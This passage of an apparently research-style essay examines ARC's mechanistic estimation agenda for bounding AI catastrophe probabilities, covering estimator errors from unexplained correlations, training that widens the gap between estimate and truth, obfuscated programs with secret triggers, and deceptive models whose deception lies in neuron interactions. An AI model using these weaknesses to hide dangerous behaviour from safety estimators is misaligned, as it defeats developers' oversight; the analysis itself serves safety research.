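and we want its average output. The estimator goes through the circuit gate by gate. It gives z1 + z2 an average of 0 and 1 + z2 an average of 1. The average of their product is the product of these averages plus the covariance of the two factors, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The explanation π is a list of the pairs of gates whose covariances the estimator should track. Every pair missing from the list gets a covariance of zero.

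With an empty list, the estimator returns 0 × 1 + 0 = 0. If the list contains the pairs that link the two factors through z2, the estimator computes a covariance of 1 and returns 1, which is correct. If a third independent input, z3, replaces the z2 in the second bracket, the estimator with an empty list again returns 0, which is now correct. Nobody could tell from the output whether the covariance was zero or had been left off the list.

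With an incomplete list, this design can sometimes return an impossible value, such as a negative average for a squared quantity or a probability above 1. Christiano and colleagues reasonably treat this as a defect to fix, although fixing it would remove one of the few signs that the list is incomplete. The sign is unreliable anyway, because an incomplete list can also give a possible value, such as an average of 0 for the circuit above.

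### A hundred identical outputs

Running the network on a few inputs hardly changes the estimate. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) imagines a network with n-bit inputs and an explanation that suggests only that the network's average output is 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. ARC thinks the estimator should then return 100/2^n, because the runs reveal only 100 of the 2^n terms in the average and give no structural reason to change the estimate for the rest. For n = 100, this is about 8 × 10^-29, whereas a sampler would return 1.

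If the network outputs 1 on every input, the sampler is exactly right and the mechanistic estimator is almost as wrong as it could be. ARC accepts this because it believes that such a network has a short explanation, and that the estimator should return 1 only after receiving it. If the network has no such explanation, the estimate would rise by 1/2^n with each input the estimator tried and would reach 1 only after it had tried them all.

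The default is partly a matter of choice. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) works through a similar case with a default of 1/2, which is natural for a circuit that outputs 0 or 1. Observing a hundred outputs of 1 then raises the estimate to 1/2 + 50/2^n. Two sensible defaults therefore give estimates near 0 and near 1/2 for a network whose true average may be 1.

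In a more recent example from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the two methods differ only in what they divide by. The task is to estimate the average, over the whole numbers up to 2^30, of a function that equals +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the others. Both methods evaluate the function at m numbers and add up the results. The sampler then divides the total by m, while the mechanistic estimator divides it by 2^30, on the presumption that the remaining values average zero and are unrelated to the ones already evaluated. ARC's researcher concedes that such an estimator "could have terrible performance", but argues that whenever the presumption of independence is false, some further argument would correct the estimate. That claim is itself a form of the no-coincidence principle, so it offers no protection if the principle fails.

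### False alarms and missed catastrophes

An estimate can be too high or too low, and the consequences differ. Suppose a reversible circuit C with n = 20 satisfies P for no describable reason, and each violation of P counts as a catastrophe. On inputs ending in 20 zeros, the true catastrophe probability is zero, but the default estimate is 2^-20, about one in a million. At a billion uses a day, a developer would expect about 950 catastrophes a day and would presumably scrap a safe system because of a false alarm.

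A missed catastrophe is worse. The Alignment Research Center considers a detector that labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions hold (for instance, the output contains an attack, the attack would work, and it would get past a filter). Each condition holds for one output in a million. If the explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10^-18. Estimating this probability takes about three million runs, a million for each condition, whereas plain sampling would need about 10^18.

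Without the part of the explanation that establishes independence, the estimator still assumes independence by default, so it multiplies the three probabilities and returns 10^-18. But suppose one mechanism inside the model triggers all three conditions, so that they always hold together. The true probability would then be 10^-6. At a billion uses a day, the model would cause about 1,000 catastrophes a day, while the estimator would predict one every billion days.

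Weaker connections can add up to errors of the same size. If a circuit outputs 1 only when k apparently unrelated fair bits are all 1, Christiano and colleagues want the estimate to be 2^-k, rising to 2^(-k+1) given an argument that two of the bits are almost always equal. Each such equality that goes unnoticed therefore makes the estimate too low by a factor of about two, and twenty of them make it too low by a factor of about a million.

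Explaining part of the structure may remove only part of the error. Wu estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids by treating all 27 constraints (nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes) as independent. This gives about 3 × 10^-5, which implies that almost certainly no valid grid exists, when there are actually about 7 × 10^21. Counting exactly how many ways the boxes can be filled, and assuming independence only for the rows and columns, raises the estimate to about 15,000, which is still too low by a factor of more than 10^17.

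An estimator can also be very accurate about ordinary behaviour and very inaccurate about rare behaviour. Christiano and colleagues imagine 15 billiard balls that start on the left half of a frictionless table and move in random directions. An estimator that treats the balls as independent predicts that the chance of finding most of them on the left approaches 50%, and that the excess over 50% shrinks exponentially with time. Within 20 seconds the chance is 50% for practical purposes. However, if all the balls start in separate columns and move almost exactly parallel to the centre line, they never collide and they stay on the left. The chance that one ball moves straight enough for t seconds is roughly 1/t, so the chance for all 15 is roughly 1/t^15. Ignoring constants, this is 10^-45 at t = 1,000, while an exponential such as e^-t has fallen to about 10^-434. For large t, almost all the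 excess comes from a rare coordinated start that the estimator leaves out.

Catastrophes often require several things to go wrong together, so positive correlations, which make the default estimate too low, are probably more worrying than negative ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) similarly says that analyzing a deceptive model one neuron at a time would find each neuron harmless, because the deception lies in how the neurons interact. ARC therefore wants to split a model into pieces that are simple and cannot combine to cause harm. Without an explanation, the estimator can only presume that the pieces cannot combine in this way.

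### Comparing the estimate with tests

Testing would probably expose the mistake about the three conditions. The estimator already needs about three million runs to measure how often each condition holds. If somebody checks all three conditions on every output from those runs, about three outputs should meet all of them, with a 95% chance of at least one. If the estimate of 10^-18 were right, the chance of at least one would be about 3 in a trillion.

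The estimator could not draw this conclusion by itself. ARC's rules forbid it to infer from a correlation on some samples that two parts of a model are correlated in general, so somebody has to make the comparison separately. Christiano and colleagues do not object to the comparison. They find 1,000 random inputs that all produce a 1 much more convincing than a heuristic argument about the average, since the argument may be missing a key consideration.

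A mismatch can also lead to the missing explanation. Christiano and colleagues were estimating the total weight of all round trips that visit each point in a network once, where a trip's weight is the product of its links' weights. One of their estimators modeled the links as drawn at random, and treated "exactly one link leaves each point" and "exactly one link enters each point" as independent events. On some networks it did much worse than a cruder method, because drawing the same link twice makes both events fail, and repeats are common when a few links have most of the weight. Correcting for repeated links fixed most of the problem.

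All this depends on the events being frequent enough to observe. Suppose the three conditions are independent except that, on one input in a trillion, a shared mechanism triggers all of them. Each condition still holds about once in a million outputs, so measuring them separately doesn't reveal the mechanism. The estimate is still 10^-18, but the true probability is about 10^-12. The table compares this case with the earlier ones and with a larger circuit that satisfies P. The last column gives the number of test runs after which the results would probably contradict the estimate. This number is about three divided by the larger of the estimated and true probabilities.

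| Case | Estimate | Truth | Predicted catastrophes at a billion uses a day | Actual catastrophes | Test runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit satisfying P, n = 20 | 10^-6 | 0 | 950 a day | None | 3 million |
| Three conditions always coincide | 10^-18 | 10^-6 | One in a billion days | 1,000 a day | 3 million |
| Circuit satisfying P, n = 40 | 10^-12 | 0 | One in about 1,100 days | None | 3 trillion |
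| Shared mechanism on one input in a trillion | 10^-18 | 10^-12 | One in a billion days | One in 1,000 days | 3 trillion |

A developer who ran a billion tests would catch the two large errors but neither of the small ones. Tests therefore limit the damage from a bad estimate, because developers can reject any estimate that the tests contradict. But developers want a mechanistic estimator for the probabilities that tests cannot measure, and tests cannot show whether the estimator works on those.

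Even a failed prediction is hard to interpret near the limit of what one can check. A simple heuristic argument predicts that a³ + b³ = c³ has solutions in positive whole numbers, about three of them with a and b up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen about 5% of the time if the argument were sound. The argument is unsound, because any large solution would have to come from a smaller one, and there are no small ones. The same kind of argument predicts rare solutions to a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, although Euler conjectured in 1769 that there were none. That prediction proved right when a solution was found in 1988. The smallest solution has d = 422,481.

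One could instead gain confidence in an estimator by testing it on moderately rare events. Wu and Hilton did this for rare outputs of small language models, finding the true probabilities by brute-force sampling with a larger computing budget than the estimators used. Estimators that extrapolated from the models' internal scores were more accurate than ordinary sampling, but less accurate than methods that searched for inputs likely to cause the rare output. These results are useful evidence about events common enough to measure with the larger budget. Trusting the same estimators on much rarer events requires assuming that the unseen cases resemble the seen ones, an assumption mechanistic estimation was supposed to avoid.

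### Leaving room for missing structure

An estimator could also hold back some probability for structure that it has not noticed, a possibility that Christiano and colleagues mention. Let q be the probability that the three conditions always coincide for some unknown reason. The estimate becomes

q × 10^-6 + (1 − q) × 10^-18.

With q = 1%, this is about 10^-8, ten billion times the original estimate. Getting it down to 10^-12 would require a q of one in a million. The estimate now depends almost entirely on q, and the explanation can lower q only by giving some reason to think it is complete. I think including such a margin would be more honest than reporting a bare 10^-18, but it would give up most of the advantage over testing unless somebody could justify a very small q.

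### Whether failure is inevitable

A mechanistic estimator need not fail on every unexplained network. It fails if its answer depends only on the explanation, the defaults and the inputs it has run, and if the unexplained regularity moves the true average away from the default. An estimator whose default was zero would be exactly right about every circuit that satisfies P, but only by luck, and the developer could not know this. Advice that asserts the answer without giving a checkable reason could also make the estimate accurate, as the previous section explained.

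Randomness without structure doesn't make the estimator fail either. In ARC's earlier circuit, only 10 input bits matter, and they have 1,024 possible settings. If the estimator has time to check only 512 of them, it uses those results and assumes an average of 1/2 for the rest. Its typical error is then about 0.011, compared with about 0.022 for 512 random samples.

ARC infers that if an estimator does worse than sampling after it receives π, then π did not fully explain the network. But matching sampling doesn't show that π is complete, because an estimator with an incomplete π can do equally well when catastrophes are too rare to appear in the samples. And if the conjecture is false, there may be no better π to replace an incomplete one.

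More explanation does not always give a better estimate. Christiano and colleagues take three unknown quantities A, B and C, each either +1 or −1, and estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid argument has doubled the error from 1 to 2. They add that someone looking for misleading arguments will usually find some.

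### Training against a wrong estimate

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the probability of catastrophe and then train the model against the estimate until it is acceptably small. Training can shrink the estimate by lowering the true probability or by widening the gap between the true probability and the estimate.

If training makes each condition ten times rarer in the model whose three conditions always coincide, the estimate falls by a factor of 1,000, from 10^-18 to 10^-21, while the true probability falls only tenfold, to 10^-7. A developer who relies on the estimate would think the model's safety had improved much more than it has.

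Training against the estimate can also make a model more dangerous. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, and the estimator multiplies their probabilities. In one model the conditions are independent and each has probability 10^-6, while in another they always coincide and each has probability 5 × 10^-7. The second model's estimate is eight times lower, so training favours it, although it is 500 billion times more likely to cause a catastrophe. False alarms also distort training, which would favour a model whose estimate and true probability are both 10^-7 over a safe model whose estimate is 10^-6 only because the estimator cannot explain it.

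When a developer chooses among many models by their estimates, errors that are rare across the candidates can become common among the models chosen. Suppose there are 10,000 candidates and the estimator is accurate on all but ten. The accurate estimates are all above 10^-9. The other ten models each have a true catastrophe probability of 10^-6, but the estimator puts it at 10^-18 because of an unexplained correlation. A developer who picks the model with the lowest estimate will always pick one of those ten, even though the estimator is accurate on 99.9% of the candidates.

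A faulty estimator would also misdirect the search for dangerous inputs. In the Alignment Research Center's basic scheme, one process adjusts the distribution of inputs to make catastrophes more likely, while another adjusts the model to make them less likely. If both rely on the same faulty estimator, the first process will concentrate on false alarms and tend to pass over inputs where the estimator misses a catastrophe.

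Wu argues that an estimator can safely use a rough guess for a component that training never meaningfully changed, because the model probably has no strategy that depends on the component's exact behaviour. This seems plausible if training ends before anyone runs the estimator. The argument is weaker once the estimate is part of the training objective, because optimizing the estimate can change any component that affects it.

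ARC hopes that train-and-explain will keep the explanation up to date as the model changes, but this works only if each new structure has a description short enough to record.

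## Whether training could produce networks without a short explanation

If the conjecture is false, that would threaten safety estimates only if training produces networks that have no short explanation. If such networks occur only at weight settings that no training run reaches, a mechanistic estimator could still work on every network a developer builds. A network with no short explanation is also easy to confuse with one whose explanation nobody can find. The developer lacks an estimate in both cases, but only a network with no short explanation counts against the conjecture.

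### Short descriptions and usable ones

If an explanation could take any amount of time to use, every network with an unusual property would have one. Suppose a network's weights take up a million bits, and the network has a property that only one in 2^1000 such networks has. Its place in a list of all the networks with that property would identify it in 999,000 bits instead of a million. Mike Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center, notes that any strange property shortens a model's description in this way. But to recover the network from its place in the list, a program would have to test up to 2^1,000,000 candidates. The conjecture is about explanations that a verifier can use in polynomial time.

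A trained network always has one description that is much quicker to use, namely the training program with its data and random seed. Winer's example is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. It had no training data, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a seed determine every weight. Rerunning the training takes a lot of compute, but far less than an amount exponential in the size of the network.

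This description shows that AlphaZero's weights came from a process that selected for winning, which is a fair reason to expect the network to win. It doesn't show how the network wins, and it gives no direct reason to expect any property that training did not select for. Winer suggests that useful advice might be a series of programs that starts with the training program, each longer and faster than the last. He describes this part of the agenda as half-baked.

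### Obfuscation

Cryptography supplies the clearest case of an explanation that exists but nobody can find. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two equally long programs with the same behaviour was the original. Most cryptographers believe it is possible. Winer writes that if somebody obfuscated a network's weights this way, standard analysis of the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case.

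The obfuscated program would still have an explanation, much like a circuit that a fast program generates from a seed. Let D be a program that never outputs 1, let π be a short explanation of why, and let D′ be the program that the obfuscator makes from D with some random bits r. The advice for D′ consists of D, r and π. The verifier reruns the obfuscator on D with r to confirm that it produces D′, then uses π to check D. Obfuscating the program a second time only adds another program and another string of random bits to the advice.

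So obfuscation does not produce a counterexample to the conjecture if D has an explanation. If D had none, D′ would presumably have none either, but obfuscation would not be the cause.

Even if the advice exists, it may be hard to find. Let g be a pseudorandom generator, a fast function that stretches n random bits into 2n bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones. For any string y of 2n bits, let T_y be the program that outputs 1 if g(x) = y and 0 otherwise. Since g has at most 2^n outputs, a random y is almost certainly not among them, and T_y then outputs 0 on every input, as does a program Z that always outputs 0. Once T_y and Z are padded to the same length and obfuscated, no efficient algorithm can distinguish them.

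If someone instead picks a secret s and sets y = g(s), then T_y outputs 1 on s. But no efficient algorithm can tell this y from a random one, so none can tell the obfuscated Z from an obfuscated program with a secret trigger.

Z has about the simplest explanation a program could have. Suppose a fast search, given only the obfuscated Z, could find advice that makes a verifier accept that the output is always 0. The search would have to succeed about as often on the program with the trigger, since otherwise it could be used to tell the two programs apart. So an efficient search either fails on the harmless program or gives false reassurance about the dangerous one. This holds even if the conjecture is true, which is why ARC wants to record structure as training adds it.

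There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce obfuscated networks, because obfuscation makes a program much larger without improving its output. The cryptographic argument shows that no method can explain every finished network, but it leaves open how hard it is to explain the networks that training usually produces.

A mathematician who spent about three months at ARC on a work trial has a related worry about logic. A circuit might always output 0 because part of it searches for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis (a famous unproved claim about the primes) up to some size, and there are none. Explaining the circuit then requires explaining why the hypothesis holds over that range. There are decent heuristic arguments for the Riemann hypothesis, so this circuit is not a counterexample to the no-coincidence conjecture. But Gödel showed that some true statements of the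 same general form have no proof from the usual axioms, and the mathematician expects a sufficiently ambitious no-coincidence principle to fail on cases like these. The mathematician once dismissed the whole attempt to combine logic with statistics, but withdrew that objection after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The mathematician still doubts the general claim but has some optimism about realistic networks.

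### What training selects for

A crude form of training could try 1,000 random changes to the weights at each step and keep the one that lowers the loss most. Recording which change was kept takes ten bits per step, so the record of a million steps is ten million bits long. Anyone with that record and the seed that generated the proposed changes can rebuild the network without repeating the comparisons.

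An earlier ARC post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, describes a similar but stronger hope that if an explanation is good at one training step, keeping it good at the next should take a change no larger than the change to the model. Gradient descent, the method developers use, is harder to analyse than random trial and error, though the post calls it very plausible that an argument for one would carry over to the other.

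The record of winning changes explains the network's low loss on its training examples, as selection did for the chosen random oracle, because every recorded choice favoured low loss. But selection doesn't explain in the same way why the three conditions for a catastrophe always coincide in the previous section's model, because training never measured whether they coincide. The cause is some structure that training built for another purpose, and the record contains that structure only because it contains the whole network.

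Let f be the fraction of networks without a short explanation among the low-loss networks that training can reach. A training method that responds only to the loss does not select against them, so it would end on one with a probability of very roughly f. This fraction could be practically zero even if the conjecture is false, or close to one if there are many more inscrutable ways of doing a task than tidy ones. Nobody has estimated f, and no experiment can measure it directly, because no test can show that a network lacks a short explanation.

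### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC that year as its executive director, describes its plan as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is "very likely to be true". The second is that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding the phenomenon was, which he puts at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He also says that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability that it will know within 6 to 12 months.

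If the conjecture is false for a reason that concerns explanations, Christiano's bet that explanations exist fails as he states it, because it covers all computations, including circuits. ARC's plan could still work if a narrower bet about trained networks held.

He argues from history that explanations exist. Someone might simulate billiard balls and find more of them on one side of the table than expected, or expect a search algorithm to work 1% of the time and see it work 99% of the time. In essentially every such case, he says, people have eventually understood the result well enough that their analysis roughly matches the experiment. Machine learning is the exception. He can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves random maths problems, but he cannot predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

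The historical record may make the bet look stronger than it is, since mathematicians tend to pursue and publish phenomena they can make progress on. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, offers the Hadamard matrix as a difficult case for the bet. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect one to exist for every size that is a multiple of 4.

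The presumption of independence predicts that no large Hadamard matrices exist. Two random rows of length 100 agree in exactly half of their positions about 7.96% of the time, and a grid of that size has 4,950 pairs of rows. Multiplying the 2^10,000 possible grids by 0.0796 once for each pair gives an expected number of about 10^-2,430 Hadamard matrices. Yet Hadamard matrices of size 100 do exist, and mathematicians can build them using finite fields. That construction explains size 100, but no known construction covers every multiple of 4. Matolcsi reports that ARC's researchers looked for a simple argument that Hadamard matrices exist for every multiple of 4 and did not find one. ARC is therefore more or less committed to thinking that this claim is false or that it has a simple explanation everyone has missed.

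The hope of finding explanations by search also rests on an analogy with the history of mathematics. Mathematicians found phenomena by hand and were then able to explain them the same way, so gradient descent may be able to find explanations for what it has produced. ARC's earlier post expressed this hope in terms of size, suggesting that if an explanation of a model with 175 billion parameters needs no more than 175 billion parameters, one could search for it alongside the model using a similar amount of compute.

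The post then gives a counterexample to that simple version. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours, fit into perhaps 200 bits, but a regularity in the game can depend on a particular moving pattern that takes far more than 200 bits to describe. The explanation can still be found in this case. The pattern matters only if it often arises by chance from random cells, so someone who spends as much computing time looking for patterns as the game spends simulating cells should come across it. This suggested a revised claim, that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it. According to the post, ARC had neither a strong argument for such a claim in the worst case nor a compelling counterexample.

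One reader of *Returning to ARC* called the plan a bet on P = NP. The comparison has some merit, because if P equalled NP, any fast way of checking explanations would yield a fast way of finding them. Christiano replied that the plan might well fail but isn't really related to P = NP. He seems right, since the bet covers only phenomena that some search has already found, and these need not include the hard cases in complexity theory.

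### Explaining a network with 432 parameters

The best test of both bets so far uses ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The networks for that task read the numbers one at a time and update a set of hidden neurons after each. The inputs come from a normal distribution, so the network's accuracy is a purely mathematical quantity.

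In ARC's sense, explaining one of these networks means producing a good mechanistic estimate of its accuracy. ARC has two standards for "good". The easier one is to do as well as random sampling does in the same computing time. The stricter one, surprise accounting, adds up, in bits, how surprising each check in the explanation was and how surprising the true accuracy remains given the estimate. ARC counts a network as fully understood when this total is no more than the number of bits of optimization used to select it.

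The smallest network that ARC discusses has 10 parameters and takes two numbers, x0 and x1, as input. It gets about one input in 13,000 wrong. Its decision depends on the sign of a0·x0 − a1·x1, where a0 and a1 are positive and take different values in different regions of the plane. In four regions, the sizes of a0 and a1 guarantee a correct answer. In the other two, a0 and a1 must be equal to guarantee one, and they are equal to within about one part in 2^11. This small difference implies an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2^11, or 1 in 12,900, which agrees with the measured rate.

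The surprise comes to about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the parameters, 4 for the comparisons in the four safe regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimization that went into the network, and considers the network fully understood.

A network with 32 parameters that works on lists of three numbers is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used the network's approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. It believes it more or less understands this network too.

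The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons, and takes lists of ten numbers. It is right 95.3% of the time. Checking regions one by one is no longer practical, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the calculation. The researchers instead looked for neurons with a recognizable function. One neuron holds approximately the largest number so far, not counting the latest. Another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. Three more compute the largest number so far minus the latest, but two of them each leave one particular earlier number out of the comparison.

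That accounts for five neurons. Most of the other eleven have dense connections, and ARC could not say what they do. The researchers used the idea to hand-build a network that is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 hidden neurons, and most of the trained network's neurons don't match any of them. They also could not handle the errors in their approximations. As a result, they could not turn what they knew into an adequate estimate of the 95.3%.

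A thousand runs of the network take about 2.9 million multiplications, or about 2,900 per run. Sampling with that much computation estimates the accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. Matching this mechanistically is a modest goal, but ARC has posed it as an open challenge and says that success would be a major research breakthrough for most of the larger networks in the collection.

Outsiders have made partial progress. One reader modelled the activity of four neurons very closely, using the largest number so far, the second-largest, and the time since the largest appeared. The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this behaviour and had not examined the other neurons. In 2026 Christiano wrote, in the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, that ARC still could not explain even the simplest networks to its own satisfaction, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would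 be "a huge milestone".

Another participant in that discussion claimed to have done it. According to an AI-written summary, the participant's software computes the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights as 0.953019, exactly matching the sampled figure. The code was private, so nobody could check it. The exact match is also a reason for doubt, because sampling would need about 180 billion random inputs before its typical error fell below half a unit in the sixth decimal place. The two figures may well come from the same inputs. On 28 September 2026, ARC's list of its latest posts included no announcement of a solution.

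### Compact proofs

In a separate line of work, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy rather than only estimate it, and used an understanding of its internals to shorten the proofs. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 17 million possible inputs, so they could also run all of them to get the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

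The transformers work in a simple way. Each gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower number, then copies what it attends to. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. Where a strategy leaves part of the network unexplained, the proof has to assume the worst case for that part. The table gives a few of the results, averaged over the 151 networks.

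| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking even those one by one | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining two uncertain quantities | 2 million | 34.9% |

A modest understanding of the network reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further is harder. A single pattern accounts for nearly all of the part of the network that directs attention, and it is about 620 times as strong as the next one. But this part is a product of several matrices, and approximating each of them separately leaves several small errors. When Gross and colleagues assumed that these errors combine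 in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large for the proof to establish anything. They speculate that in many cases there is no short, human-readable description of why such errors don't build up.

This result is weak evidence of unexplained structure, because it mainly shows how much harder it is to prove something than to have good grounds for expecting it. Suppose a hundred unrelated errors are each +1 or −1. Their sum typically has a magnitude of about 10, but a proof must allow for 100. The presumption of independence predicts the 10 without any advice, so errors that mostly cancel are not a coincidence, and the conjecture does not require a reason for them. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic guarantees.

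Later papers extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, and found that its explanation gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier explanations of the same networks. It argued that the earlier explanations were incomplete. If so, researchers can easily mistake a partial explanation for a full one. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) found that one layer of a network trained on clock arithmetic approximately computes an integral. It aimed to bound the layer's behaviour in time proportional to the layer's number of parameters, without running the layer on every input.

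All of these proofs needed people to work out the explanation first. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate that step. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe a model's activity at many layers as a combination of shared features. In principle, a proof can follow these features through the model. At each layer, the proof multiplies the previous error bound by the most that the layer can amplify an error, then adds any new error from that layer. If each of ten layers could double an error, the bound on an initial error would grow about a thousandfold.

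The main experiments used a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. The bounds were informative for a single feedforward layer but useless for the whole model. Part of the difficulty is that features interact. On average, the strongest feature at a neuron supplied only 30% of the total signal, and training the crosscoder to avoid interactions raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. Compact proofs were roughly at this stage in June 2026. They worked on toy networks but gave no useful bounds for a complete language model, even a tiny one.

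### How much a failed search shows

None of this work has found a network that anyone can show has no short explanation. The failed attempts to find explanations might still be evidence that some networks have none, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely researchers were to find a short explanation if one existed.

Suppose someone is 90% confident that the 432-parameter network has a short explanation, and thinks that if it does, there was a 20% chance of somebody finding it by now. Since nobody has, their confidence should drop to 88%. These figures are invented, but the drop would be similarly small for any low chance of success. Confidence that explanations are easy to find should fall further. Someone who gives this a 45% chance, and thinks that if it were true there was a 60% chance of somebody succeeding by now, should drop to about 25%.

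Even this second update may be too large. ARC claims that an algorithm with a computing budget like that of training could find the explanation. Most of the failed attempts so far have involved people looking at weights. Nobody has run the automated search, because nobody has settled on what it should optimize.

An exhaustive search would be much better evidence about whether a short explanation exists. If ARC had a fixed estimator, someone could take a small network and try every advice string of up to 30 bits, about two billion strings. If none made the estimator accurate, the network would have no explanation that short for that estimator. A different estimator might still succeed, so the result would mean little until most people accepted one estimator design. As with circuits, no single small network could refute a claim about how explanation length grows with network size.

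Winer remarks that continued failure to find good toy examples would be a huge red flag. This is best read as a warning mainly about ARC's ability to carry out its plan. It would become a warning that short explanations may not exist if ARC had a search method that reliably explained some families of trained networks but kept failing on others of the same size.

### Facts learned from data

Matolcsi thinks the plan will fail for a reason that cannot be seen in small networks. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama". The history of American politics explains why, but nothing inside the network does. The network learned this from its data as a brute fact, so an explanation of the network has to take it as given.

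It is unclear how much an explanation should be allowed to take as given. If it may assume that "Obama" follows "Barack", it might also assume that the model behaves well when asked to, since both were regularities in training. An estimator using this "explanation" would return a low probability of catastrophe for a deceptive model. If an explanation may assume too little, the search for one could waste computation. For example, a model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning how the two facts are connected. A search rewarded for connecting them might try to derive Newton's theory of gravity instead of explaining the model's deception.

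Matolcsi puts the chance that ARC's ambitious plan works at about zero. He says that ARC's own researchers usually gave it 10% to 20%.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had changed its position. It used to expect that some logical facts, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns, would have to count as brute facts. It now holds that in a purely computational setting an explanation must account for everything. Given a chess program's weights and the rules of chess, an estimator should be able to work out how much losing its queen lowers the program's chance of winning, more accurately than one could by playing a batch of games. ARC now allows brute facts only where the data come from an unknown source, such as the internet.

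He also thinks the worry about wasted budgets has mostly gone away for computational settings. ARC now wants a single explanation that captures all the learned structure, with roughly as many parameters as the network, instead of a separate explanation for each behaviour. The estimator would calculate finer details that have no structure if it has the time.

Christiano would handle facts about the world by preferring simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model's weights. But the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that looks for the simplest set of facts should not assume it.

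Memorized facts do not seem to make explanations too long. A network that has memorized a million unrelated facts of 20 bits each must store 20 million bits, so a list of the facts need not be longer than the weights. The difficulty is separating the facts from the machinery that uses them, and Christiano's reply on this point is an untested proposal. In an earlier exchange with Matolcsi, another ARC researcher conceded that no realistic use of the method for alignment can avoid the question, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data.

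The new position makes ARC easier to prove wrong. The AlgZoo networks contain no facts about the world, so ARC cannot blame brute facts for a failure to explain them. Christiano expects that if the plan fails, it will probably fail already in settings like these.

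## Falling back to average-case estimation

If some networks have no short explanation, a developer can settle for an estimator that is accurate on average over networks drawn from a stated distribution. Such an estimator may not need advice, so it wouldn't matter that some networks have no good advice. However, the developer gives up any bound on the error for a particular network, including one chosen by an adversary or produced by training. ARC has proved average-case guarantees for some random networks without using the no-coincidence conjecture.

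### Cumulant propagation

ARC's main result is for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each layer multiplies its n inputs by an n × n matrix of weights and then applies an activation function such as ReLU to each result. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* gives an algorithm for estimating a network's average output over Gaussian inputs when the weights are independent Gaussian draws with variance 2/n. The algorithm receives the actual weights and returns a separate estimate for each network, but the guarantee on its error holds only on average over networks.

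The algorithm works with cumulants, which are summary statistics of a distribution. The first cumulant of a quantity is its mean, and the second cumulants are variances and covariances. Third and higher cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. Setting the covariance of two quantities to zero applies the presumption of independence to them, and setting the higher cumulants that link several quantities to zero extends it to larger groups.

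The inputs are the easy part. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and all their other cumulants are zero. Consider a tiny network in which two neurons receive

z1 = x1 and z2 = 0.6x1 + 0.8x2.

The algorithm can calculate exactly how multiplying by weights changes cumulants. Here z1 and z2 each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6.

ReLU is harder, because a few cumulants do not determine the average of ReLU(z). The algorithm replaces ReLU with a polynomial, choosing the one with the smallest mean squared error for a Gaussian input that has the estimated mean and variance. For z1 the best quadratic is about 0.20 + 0.50z + 0.20z². The cumulants of a polynomial in z follow from the cumulants of z. For two neurons whose inputs have correlation ρ, the covariance of their outputs is

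ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …

The quadratic supplies the first two terms. At ρ = 0.6 they add up to 0.1786, and the true covariance is 0.1796.

The next layer repeats both steps. Suppose a neuron in it receives the first neuron's output minus half of the second's. This input has a mean of about 0.199 and a variance of about 0.247. An algorithm that tracks only means and covariances treats the input as Gaussian and estimates the neuron's average output at 0.314. The true average is 0.261, so the estimate is 20% too high. Both earlier neurons output zero on 35% of inputs, so the new neuron's input is exactly zero on at least those inputs, but a Gaussian variable with nonzero variance has zero probability of being exactly zero.

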